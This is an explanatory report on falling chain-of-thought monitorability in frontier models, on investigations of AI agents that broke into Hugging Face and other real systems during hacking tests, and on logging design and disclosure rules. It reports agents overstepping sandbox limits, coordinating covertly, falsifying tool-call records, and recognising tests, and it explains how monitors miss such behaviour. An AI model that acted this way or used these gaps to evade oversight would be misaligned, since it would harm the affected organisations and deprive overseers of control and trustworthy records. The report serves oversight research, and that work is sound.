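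Part of the improvement in the action-only score is real. Astra's final answers mentioned the patient's guess more often than Sol's did, so they contained some of the evidence missing from its reasoning. In this respect, Astra would be better for a clinic that sees only the answers but worse for a developer who reads the reasoning. Other gains came from quirks of the tests. For example, in a test of whether an agent asks for confirmation before acting, Astra's lead at medium effort depended mostly on two runs in which the monitor had misjudged Sol.

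OpenAI also tested Astra with its reasoning turned off. Astra could do far more in this setting than earlier models could, including tasks where it had to answer immediately with a number, without writing out any working. With reasoning off, a monitor can read only the model's actions. OpenAI has no plans to offer this setting to customers, so they can't use Astra in its least monitorable form, but most outsiders also can't measure what it can do that way.

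### What outside testers found

AISI tested Astra before its release, and OpenAI published the results in the system card:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| No-CoT time horizon in mathematics | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| CoT controllability | 48% | 93% |

The horizon, measured at a 50% success rate, rose almost ninefold between the two models. AISI warns that contamination may have inflated Astra's figure, because some of the competition problems may have been in its training data. Remembering an answer takes much less computation than working it out, so contamination would distort a no-CoT test more than most. It probably doesn't explain the whole increase, since OpenAI's own tests without reasoning also showed a large one.

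Astra had much less control over longer stretches of reasoning. OpenAI's own test gave lower figures but an even larger relative increase. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction about its reasoning text 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Six months earlier, OpenAI had found such control reassuringly low in every model it tested.

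On one physics problem, for example, OpenAI asked each model to alternate capital and small letters throughout its reasoning. GPT-5.5 spent much of its text discussing whether to obey, then reasoned normally. Sol switched to a calculation written mostly in symbols. Astra alternated its letters from the first word and still wrote a readable derivation. All three got the right answer. Astra's odd capitals would not hide anything from a monitor, but a model with the same control over its reasoning text could make that text less trustworthy by choosing what to leave out.

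AISI could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, although it was more compressed than that of Sol or GPT-5.5 and contained more phrases with no clear meaning. Some of these phrases would probably make sense to a reader who knew the context. AISI read single exchanges, but it has early evidence that the reasoning becomes less legible in the later steps of a long task, where legibility matters most for monitoring an agent.

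OpenAI's interface gives outside monitors summaries of Astra's reasoning, but it didn't return them consistently, and up to 80% were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. AISI had planned to use these summaries for its own monitoring during such tests. The fault is in the delivery of the summaries rather than in the network, so OpenAI could presumably correct it without training a new model.

AISI measured abilities that could help a model avoid detection, but did not test whether Astra does avoid it. AISI also ran out of time for its planned tests of Astra as an agent. It made no claim about the model's overall monitorability, so the main evidence on that comes from OpenAI itself.

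### How weaker monitoring affects other results

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cites a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks as evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But the number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and how much of that misbehaviour the monitor detects. If a monitor detected 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags while misbehaving just as often.

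A loss that large seems unlikely for conspicuous behaviour, because OpenAI's monitor for live use of Astra reads actions as well as reasoning, and OpenAI says that highly destructive actions are usually easy to spot. A large loss is more plausible for subtle behaviour, such as doing safety research badly on purpose. A monitor can't easily distinguish this from an honest failure by reading the actions alone. So the halving is fairly good evidence about deleted files and broken permissions, but weaker evidence about deliberate underperformance.

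A related difficulty affected Apollo Research's tests of Astra. Apollo had three days with the model and could read its chain of thought for two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But across all of Apollo's tests, Astra wrote that it might be in an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at very high reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum effort. GPT-5.5's rate was 27.7% at very high effort. Apollo couldn't make the more useful comparison with Sol because it had no access to Sol's reasoning.

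Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. The awareness figures are minimums because they count only the suspicions that Astra wrote down. A model that writes less could appear less aware of tests even if it is just as aware.

### The dispute over the cause

The argument about Astra began before anyone outside OpenAI had seen these results. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI was using a technique that would make its models reveal less of their reasoning. The day before the release, Marcus (2026) warned in *Red Alert* that the technique might make monitoring difficult or impossible. Two days after the release, Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had cautioned against a race toward models that can't be monitored.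 Pachocki had co-written *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the 2025 paper that asked developers to measure and report how well their models' reasoning can be monitored.

A model with recurrent depth runs some of its layers more than once for each token. OpenAI says that Astra makes only limited use of this technique and that its total depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI attributes the fall in monitorability to rising capability. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) accepts that OpenAI can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring.

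The system card gives several reasons for OpenAI's view. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant part of Astra's training graded the reasoning text directly, which is the best-known way to make that text unreliable. It is also quite confident that changes to the architecture don't explain the rise in controllability. Controllability rose along with the model's capability without a chain of thought. It also rose during reinforcement learning, while the architecture stayed the same, so training must have contributed.

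Critics think the fall is too large for this explanation. Extrapolating from earlier models, they would have expected Astra's no-CoT horizon to be about 5 to 9 minutes, not 30. They also note that in March OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning reduced controllability, so a general rise in capability doesn't obviously explain why it now increased it. As one alternative, they suggest that newer training data contains many public discussions of how developers monitor reasoning, and that a model could learn from these what monitors look for.

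The comparison at matching lengths weakens some critics' point that the losses are concentrated in tests where a model's reasoning could count against it, such as those on destructive actions. Cheating on an impossible programming task is as incriminating as most of the behaviour in the suite, yet most of the gap on that task disappeared when Astra wrote more.

OpenAI's depth figure is informative, but less so than it may appear. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three and a half years before Astra. At the growth rate Sheffield and colleagues estimated, depth would roughly double in that time even without looping. A model within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth is therefore not unusually deep for its date, which supports OpenAI's description of Astra's recurrent depth as limited.

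However, the fall in monitorability is relative to Sol, and the figure doesn't show how Astra's depth compares with Sol's. Astra could be up to twice as deep as Sol if Sol is as deep as GPT-4, or up to four times as deep if Sol has half of GPT-4's depth.

Even doubling a model's depth could greatly increase what it can do without writing out its steps. In the small transformers that He and colleagues trained, each doubling of the layers nearly quadrupled the number of rearrangements a model could follow this way. Competition mathematics is a very different task, and a large model may gain much less from extra depth.

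OpenAI's denial is also narrower than some readers have assumed, because the statement in the system card concerns controllability. It is compatible with OpenAI's November study, which found that some architectural changes do improve no-CoT reasoning. Recurrent depth could have raised no-CoT capability, and so shortened the reasoning that monitors read, without directly affecting how well Astra follows instructions about that reasoning.

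### Why comparing releases can't settle it

Between Sol and Astra, OpenAI changed the mix of its pretraining data, the grading in reinforcement learning, the training against attempts to bypass safety rules, and the architecture. The difference between the two models' scores combines the effects of all these changes:

M(Astra) − M(Sol) = a + p + r + e

Here M is a monitor's score, a is the effect of the architecture, p the effect of pretraining, r the effect of reinforcement learning, and e the effect of everything else, including the ways these changes affect one another. The tests measure only M, so if the score fell by 20 points, they could not show whether the architecture accounted for 2 of those points or 15.

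Adding older models to the comparison is of limited help because developers usually improve several things at once in each release. A trend line through many models can show that Astra is unusual, as the critics argue, but not which of its unusual features is responsible. A new training method could also cause a jump in the trend even if the architecture stayed the same.

A better experiment would be to train two models on the same data with the same rewards, one with repeated layers and one without, and run both on the same monitorability tests. This would isolate a, at least at that size. Training pairs that differ only in their rewards could isolate r in the same way. OpenAI could run such experiments on smaller models, but the effects might change with scale, and training several versions of Astra to check would be too expensive. Outsiders would need access to the training process.

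The two sides also disagree less than their use of "capability" suggests. A model's capability results from its architecture, data and training. If looping the layers makes a model better at mathematics and therefore less reliant on written reasoning, both the architecture and the increased capability contribute to that decline. It would be useful for developers to know whether another design could have reached the same capability with more of its reasoning in text. Comparing Sol with Astra can't show this, because Sol is also less capable.

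### The Institute's forecast and what followed

AISI had expected a decline of this kind. *Loss of Oversight*, its May 2026 report, described how the foundations of oversight were likely to erode unless developers intervened. The experts it interviewed expected models to need written reasoning less as they improved, which would weaken the strongest argument for reading it. Taylor, describing the report, says many of them hoped to replace this with training for oversight, which means deliberately training models to be easier to check. Most such methods were at an early stage, but many of the experts thought enough work could make them a central part of oversight.

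The experts disagreed about whether these methods would keep working. A model might learn to look transparent only when it detects a training exercise, then behave differently in real use. They also disagreed about whether honeypots, staged opportunities to misbehave, provide meaningful evidence. Apollo's experience with Astra illustrates the problem with honeypots, since a model may behave well because it identifies the situation as a likely test.

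AISI then tracked the properties that monitorability depends on in its pre-release tests of leading models. Taylor and colleagues reported on December 2 that many of these properties were weakening. This supports the direction of the May forecast across several developers, but it is weaker evidence about speed. The finding that some properties weakened faster than expected relies on the researchers' own expectations, because the May report was based on interviews and made no numerical prediction.

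凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on AISI's findings, reports that Astra could solve problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model tested earlier had got beyond about 6 minutes. The system card's estimate for Astra was nine minutes lower, which suggests giving the exact number little weight, but both estimates are at least five times the previous best.

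Recent models were also better at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when researchers asked them to, although they still struggled to do so across tens of thousands of words. AISI limited this result to explicitly instructed models and gave no figures for how often anything similar happens in ordinary use. When OpenAI and AISI instructed models to evade monitors in tests, the newest models succeeded more often than earlier ones, mainly on simpler tasks.

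AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning. But it saw no sign that the decline would reverse by itself, and it expects that monitors may reliably detect fewer kinds of misbehaviour from actions or reasoning text alone.

### Anthropic and Google

A Google model gives some reason to think that the decline isn't specific to OpenAI. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than the company's earlier models. This makes it less likely that a cause confined to OpenAI, such as a mistake in one training run, explains the whole trend. Monitorability may still have declined for different reasons, and by different amounts, in Gemini 4 Argon and Astra.

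In one evaluation before its release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. These results don't show how the two models rank against Astra, whose rate was 41% to 51% in Apollo's tests, because the tasks differed and some may have looked more artificial than others.

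A high figure of this kind makes good behaviour in the test less convincing, since the model may have behaved well because it expected someone to check. But evaluators know about the suspicion only because the model wrote it down. A model that recognised every test without mentioning it would score 0% on this measure and be harder to evaluate than Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, before Mythos 5.2, argues that the models it covers are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations it lists include that these capabilities may be stronger, and models may recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. Astra's jump in no-CoT capability came only a month later, so a developer that makes this kind of argument for one model would need to measure the abilities again before relying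 on the argument for the next model.

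## Investigations of incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a data-sharing site. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research then studied what the agents had done and written. Their report, dated August 26, shows how reliable an AI system's records are after a serious failure.

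### The Hugging Face break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of secret data called a flag. Some of the tasks are impossible, because the specified flaw doesn't lead to the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

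While looking for ways to cheat, agents stuck on these tasks found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they reached production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

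OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. On June 27, a security alert led staff to agents that were already using the store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI replaced the store and wiped its messages, but agents started a new board within days.

OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of them during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also seen the address of OpenAI's package store. Each company held part of the evidence, and they needed to compare it to be confident they were investigating the same attack.

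### Gaps in the records

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw reasoning.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, the investigators picked random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set held only about 30% of the activity. It then supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time, the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them and found the probable author of six more.

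Wijk and colleagues did not learn that agents had falsified some tool-call records until they had the larger set of transcripts. They found falsified records in about 7% of the transcripts and, as far as they could tell, only in small tests. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors read. Both findings could be true if the graders and monitors read a different log, but Wijk and colleagues thought a grader would probably have used transcripts like theirs.

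The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the time, for example by running a date command, and estimated the rest. Resets of the agents' containers, the closed environments they worked in, had erased records of some activity, and some transcripts stopped early. The investigators had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

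The surviving records were also too long for people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them on purpose. Keeping complete records is therefore not enough if investigators can check only a small part of them.

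### Motives that the actions didn't show

The agents' reasoning text suggests that their main motive was something other than stealing the answers to their tasks, although they seem to have been doing that if judged by their actions alone, and OpenAI describes the attack that way. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They didn't submit the calculated flags because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so they could have passed by submitting them.

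Most of the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face to learn how this imagined scorer worked. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. According to its labels, 97 were interested in the scorer, and this was the main motive for about 60. For about 30, the main motive was to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, most of the agents would still have had a reason to attack even if the answers had been better protected.

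The reasoning also showed that agents often knew the attack was outside their task. In all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a person, and none did. The message board contained some evidence of motives, but its messages were terse and hard to interpret without the reasoning around them.

OpenAI says that the reasoning monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is made in hindsight about a known attack, but it is plausible because the agents wrote so openly about their plans. Before the incident, OpenAI had focused this kind of monitoring more on its staff's use of coding agents than on research tests.

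### When the reasoning misleads

Anthropic's experience shows the danger of relying too heavily on reasoning text. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

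Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 stored transcripts. The search missed some transcripts of runs with internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January, among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Without stored transcripts, Anthropic would have had little chance of finding the January incident seven months later.

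In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed everything was simulated. It based this on what the models had written in their reasoning. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such a strong claim on that basis.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the run in isolation, and they classified 79% of the results as likely signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning contained clear recognition of such signs at only about 1% of its actions.

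Anthropic also edited the evidence in the transcript and reran the model from different points. In reruns that started just before the model committed to its plan, stronger signs of a real system raised the share in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. The model abandoned its original route to PyPI only when a tool result explicitly identified the host as being on the public internet. The model's stated belief therefore explained its behaviour poorly, except when the evidence was unambiguous.

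Reruns also made another incident look less reassuring. An internal research model had stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, but when Anthropic restarted it from points in the same transcript, it usually carried on. A transcript records only one of the ways a run could have gone, so investigators learn more if they can also rerun the model. Wijk and colleagues couldn't rerun the main model in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it.

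The reasoning still helped to tell similar attacks apart. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, partly because the company shared its name with the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Clearer instructions might therefore have helped with Opus 4.7, whereas Mythos 5 needed to be much better at weighing evidence against its own plan.

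Misleading reasoning can also cause monitors to miss incidents. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run. They would have caught the other incidents Anthropic studied in depth, but they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because its reasoning led them to judge that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught these behaviours. Monitors should therefore check a model's claims about its surroundings against the tool results.

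### An incident with deliberate internet access

AISI also had an incident during its own tests of hacking ability. Its *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Willison (2026) quotes the technical report's count of 19 such actions in 122 attempts at two challenges between July 25 and 28, with no known harm. According to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, the actions occurred in 10 of the attempts, or about 8%. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

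Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose. Any outside connection in the network log is a warning if an agent isn't supposed to be online, but when access is allowed, the log also contains many legitimate connections, so investigators need a record of what the agent had permission to do. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI saw signs of "potentially deceptive behaviours". Investigators also need evidence of intent, because a list of connections can't establish deception.

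### How far the cases can be trusted

All these incidents happened in hacking tests with some safeguards turned off, so they are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. AISI's 8% applies to two challenges under deliberately permissive conditions. The cases also come only from organisations that kept detailed transcripts and chose to publish. Anthropic's fourth case shows that even a large search can miss an incident.

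Companies also influence what outsiders can report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. Agents had been using improvised message boards since May and broke further into OpenAI's own systems on July 19. OpenAI could also redact the report and allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that worries about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

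The Hugging Face attack shows which evidence the investigators lacked, but it only suggests how much each missing record would have helped, because nobody can rerun the attack with better records and compare the two investigations.

### Designing records for an investigation

The clearest lesson is to write records where the agent can't reach them. In the Hugging Face case, the agents could edit log files inside their containers, but this didn't affect the investigators' transcripts, which came from a separate mechanism. Even a separate log can contain false information if the agent can interfere with the software that sends it data. The service that receives a request should therefore keep its own record, as the airline's booking system does.

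Agents also need separate identities. Until early July, many of OpenAI's agents used the same credential for the package store. OpenAI then removed that credential from new work, but the new message board still had no way to verify who had written a message. The investigators had to match messages to transcripts, and at first they weren't sure that each name belonged to a single agent. The agents couldn't verify who had written a message either, and after one accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. If the store had given each agent its own credential and logged it with every message, much of the matching would have been unnecessary.

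Developers should keep the raw reasoning too, because it provided the best evidence of motive in OpenAI's investigation and showed Anthropic that its first explanation was wrong. It will be less useful for models that write less of it, such as GPT-6 Astra.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out more fully what a record must contain. They list five conditions for a sound audit and argue that it needs all of them:

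| Dimension | Auditor's question | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows a database call but not its arguments or result |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log shows an email but not the earlier version that a policy check blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | A rule requires approval, but the log has no field for approvals |
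| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log shows one agent's call but not which agent assigned the task |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Someone could change an entry without leaving a trace |

If a log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell whether an agent followed a rule that required approval, however many events the log contains. Before developers design the log, they therefore have to know which rules they will want to check.

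For integrity, Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels: no protection, logs that only allow additions, hash chains and digital signatures. In a hash chain, each entry eᵢ gets a short fingerprint

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ),

where H is a function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result. Changing entry 50 changes its fingerprint and every later one, so the alteration shows. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, but couldn't forge a signature without the signing key. Neither method helps if an entry was false when the system wrote it, as with the altered tool calls at OpenAI.

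The paper groups the practical mechanisms into three classes called detect, enforce and recover. Developers detect gaps by scanning code and settings before release. A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, though these are only indirect evidence about the quality of the projects' records.

Software can enforce rules by checking each tool call before it runs, and can write a signed record of the call. The tool that Nian and colleagues tested added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is negligible compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It recorded which agent made a call but not the full chain of agents that led to it, so it would only partly have solved the attribution problem in the Hugging Face case.

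The paper's method for recovering evidence when logs are missing uses a faint statistical pattern that each agent leaves in its choice of words. In groups of four to six agents, an auditor with the key to this pattern could attribute 82% to 87% of the tokens in the final text to the right agent. In a harder test with every agent identifier removed, agent-level attribution was only about 22% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods.

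The researchers got all these results with their own tools, and they haven't yet fully audited a deployed system. The recovery method also works only if the developer built in the patterns beforehand. It can suggest who wrote a passage, but it can't establish whether an agent broke a rule or restore an altered record.

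## Surveys of disclosure, and the rules that require it

The researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack could ask OpenAI for transcripts, but a hospital choosing an AI assistant usually has only what developers publish. Two recurring surveys measure how much developers disclose, one for agents and one for the companies that build the models those agents use.

### Agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as they stood on December 31, 2025, including chat assistants, browsers that act for the user, and platforms on which businesses build their own agents. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers, but ran no tests. They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Safety fields were the most often empty, at 135 of 240.

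| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Detailed record of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summarised reasoning, without detailed records of tool use | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |
| Safety report on the agent itself | 4 |
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by third parties | 23 |

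Nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a buyer can often find a long safety report on the model but nothing on how it behaves with a particular product's tools, memory and permissions. The scaffold experiments suggest that a report on the model is a poor substitute for one on the product.

The survey also covers what an agent reveals to the websites it visits. Seven agents have published stable details that let a website recognise their traffic, while six look like an ordinary person's browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, so a website can verify where they came from. After an incident, a website's log would be much less useful if the agent looked like any other visitor.

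### Models

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using each company's flagship model. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. They settled the rest by discussion, and companies could then contest their scores. The average score was 40.69, with IBM highest at 95 and xAI and Midjourney lowest at 14.

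The average in 2024 was 58, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because only nine indicators stayed the same. Still, seven of the nine companies that appeared in both years scored lower. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

Four indicators concern the model's design, origins and running costs. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI satisfied none of them. Only AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta described their architecture in detail, and all five let anyone download the model's weights, so outsiders could have studied much of the design anyway. No company with a closed flagship model did this, so outsiders can't calculate opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation without readable text,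 for most of the leading closed models.

Companies published more about test results than about how to check them. Twelve of the 13 companies reported capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. At least six had no public protocol for version changes, which makes it harder for customers to know whether an old test result still applies.

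Google told Wan and colleagues that exact computing figures, combined with details of the architecture and training data, could reveal its methods to competitors and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. Anthropic gave the same general answer for 27 indicators, about competitive advantage and intellectual property. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose far more, but IBM estimates its model cost only about $10 million to build, so its secrets may be worth less to competitors.

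### Audits of whole systems

Audits could fill some of these gaps, but few examine whether a system is easy to audit. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026), a review published in August, covers work on audits that consider how an AI system's parts fit together or how the system fits its surroundings. Of the 4,259 documents collected, 58 qualified. Forty of the 58 assessed technical performance, but only seven (12.1%) assessed auditability, which includes whether auditors can inspect a system and how much effort that takes.

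Nearly two-thirds of the documents proposed a method instead of applying an existing one. Some also drew conclusions about a system from tests of its model. One audit of "systems" for diagnosing skin cancer measured only how accurately the model classified images.

Limited access partly explains this. About three-quarters of the audits were internal, and only about a quarter discussed involving outside vendors. If a hospital's assistant runs on a rented model, the hospital's auditors may be unable to examine the component most likely to cause an error. Davis and colleagues contrast this with medical devices, where a shared international audit programme gives regulators full access.

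The review's sample is mostly academic, and it is dated because the searches took place in November 2024. It misses recent work on agents, as well as audits that companies kept private. The 12.1% figure also reflects what auditors chose to assess, so it doesn't show how many systems can be audited.

### What documents leave out

An empty field in a survey may mean that a company did nothing, that it kept its work private, or that the researchers missed something it published. To measure how much their own search had missed, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent repeat it for six companies that hadn't submitted reports. On average, the agent found more than the people did on 13 of the 100 indicators for each company, and the people found more on eight. The final reports combined both searches, since either search alone would have understated what the companies disclosed.

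Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into the survey. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they could add information that wasn't public before. Only four of the 30 agent developers gave Staufer and colleagues substantive comments on their entries.

A filled field can also mislead. An agent counts as having visible reasoning even if the text doesn't faithfully reflect how it reached its answer. A detailed account of how well monitors work, like the one OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra, would earn the same single point for risk evaluation as a much thinner one that met the standard. To find out whether an airline could reconstruct how a wrong booking happened from its assistant's log, someone has to stage a wrong booking and try.

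Both surveys also cover only products on the market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's internal tests, so a survey of products would have missed them. The surveyed models also soon become outdated. Wan and colleagues scored the flagship models of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

### Why developers hide raw reasoning

Many developers withhold the raw chain of thought and show users a summary written by another model. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it cited three reasons for doing this: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. The competitive worry is that other companies could train models on the reasoning text and so copy an expensive ability cheaply.

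The monitoring argument is that showing users only a summary gives the company less reason to train the model's reasoning itself. If users could read all of the reasoning, including rude remarks about their questions or half-formed dangerous ideas, screenshots would embarrass the company. It would then be tempted to train the model to write more presentable reasoning, which can teach the model to hide its intent. If users see only a summary, the company can clean up the summary and leave the reasoning alone.

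This is a good reason to keep raw reasoning from the public, but a weak reason to keep it from evaluators. If a government institute reads the text under a confidentiality agreement, the company faces no pressure from embarrassing screenshots. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check that the company avoids shaping the reasoning, and training on the answers alone still shapes the hidden text to some extent.

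Evaluators lose important information when they see only summaries of a model's reasoning. Suppose the side-effects assistant reasons that the leaflet is unclear about dizziness, that the user seems anxious, and that a plain "no" would be kinder. An accurate summary might read "Checked the leaflet and considered the user's concerns", which omits the decision to say "no" out of kindness, the cause of the error. The evaluator can't tell whether the model or the summariser left it out. Summaries also hide how long the reasoning was and whether it was legible, and they may be missing altogether, as AISI found with Astra.

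### What the rules require

The European Union has the most direct rule, a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* asks developers to report on monitorability, and as Constantin reported, the code makes this a filing to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models.

The relevant part of the code covers only the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". Developers must give the AI Office a report on each one that describes its architecture at a high level and explains how it differs from their earlier models. They must also report changes that could affect how the whole industry manages serious risks. These include new architectures that greatly improve capability or efficiency, and anything that bears on whether safety measures still work, for which the code gives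 the example of a chain of thought that is harder for people to read.

Astra's reasoning was shorter and more compressed than its predecessor's, which seems to be the kind of change the code is meant to cover. But the code doesn't specify how to measure legibility or set a threshold for it, so each company decides what to test. The full report goes to the regulator, and the public is entitled at most to a summary.

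The code also requires signatories to give enough independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, including any chains of thought, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. Companies can therefore keep raw reasoning from the public while still showing it to outside evaluators.

By the time of Wan and colleagues' survey, seven of the 13 companies it covered, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed the whole code. xAI had signed part of it, and five, including Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had signed none of it. Companies that don't sign still have to comply with the Act in some other way, and penalties have been possible since August 2, 2026.

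The Act requires much less of systems built on these models. Davis and colleagues count only two duties that apply directly to general-purpose AI systems rather than models: labelling output as artificial and cooperating with the authorities. A company that adds an unreadable memory to a rented model could make its product much harder to evaluate without having to file the report on design changes that the code requires.

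California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and of any role outside evaluators played. They must send the state government summaries of risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. Neither state has an equivalent of the EU's clause on legibility.

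California's rules on incidents come closest to requiring disclosure of designs that make models harder to evaluate. A developer must report when a model deceives it to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially raises catastrophic risk. The developer doesn't have to report a new design that would make such deception harder to detect.

### Redwood's proposal

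Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (September 2026) would make information about such designs public and have outsiders verify it. Companies would regularly report the approximate opaque serial depth of their near-frontier models, including the deepest model in more than trivial use and the models their staff use most.

"Near-frontier" covers any general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, even a research prototype the company does not plan to release. Redwood wants prototypes included because a company can abandon a design more easily early in its development, and because public research on monitorability would otherwise fall behind private work on new architectures.

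Each company would publish its method of calculating depth and apply it to open models too, so that it couldn't use a favourable calculation for its own model alone. OpenAI's statement that Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth doesn't meet this standard, because outsiders can't turn the comparison into a number without GPT-4's architecture, which OpenAI hasn't published.

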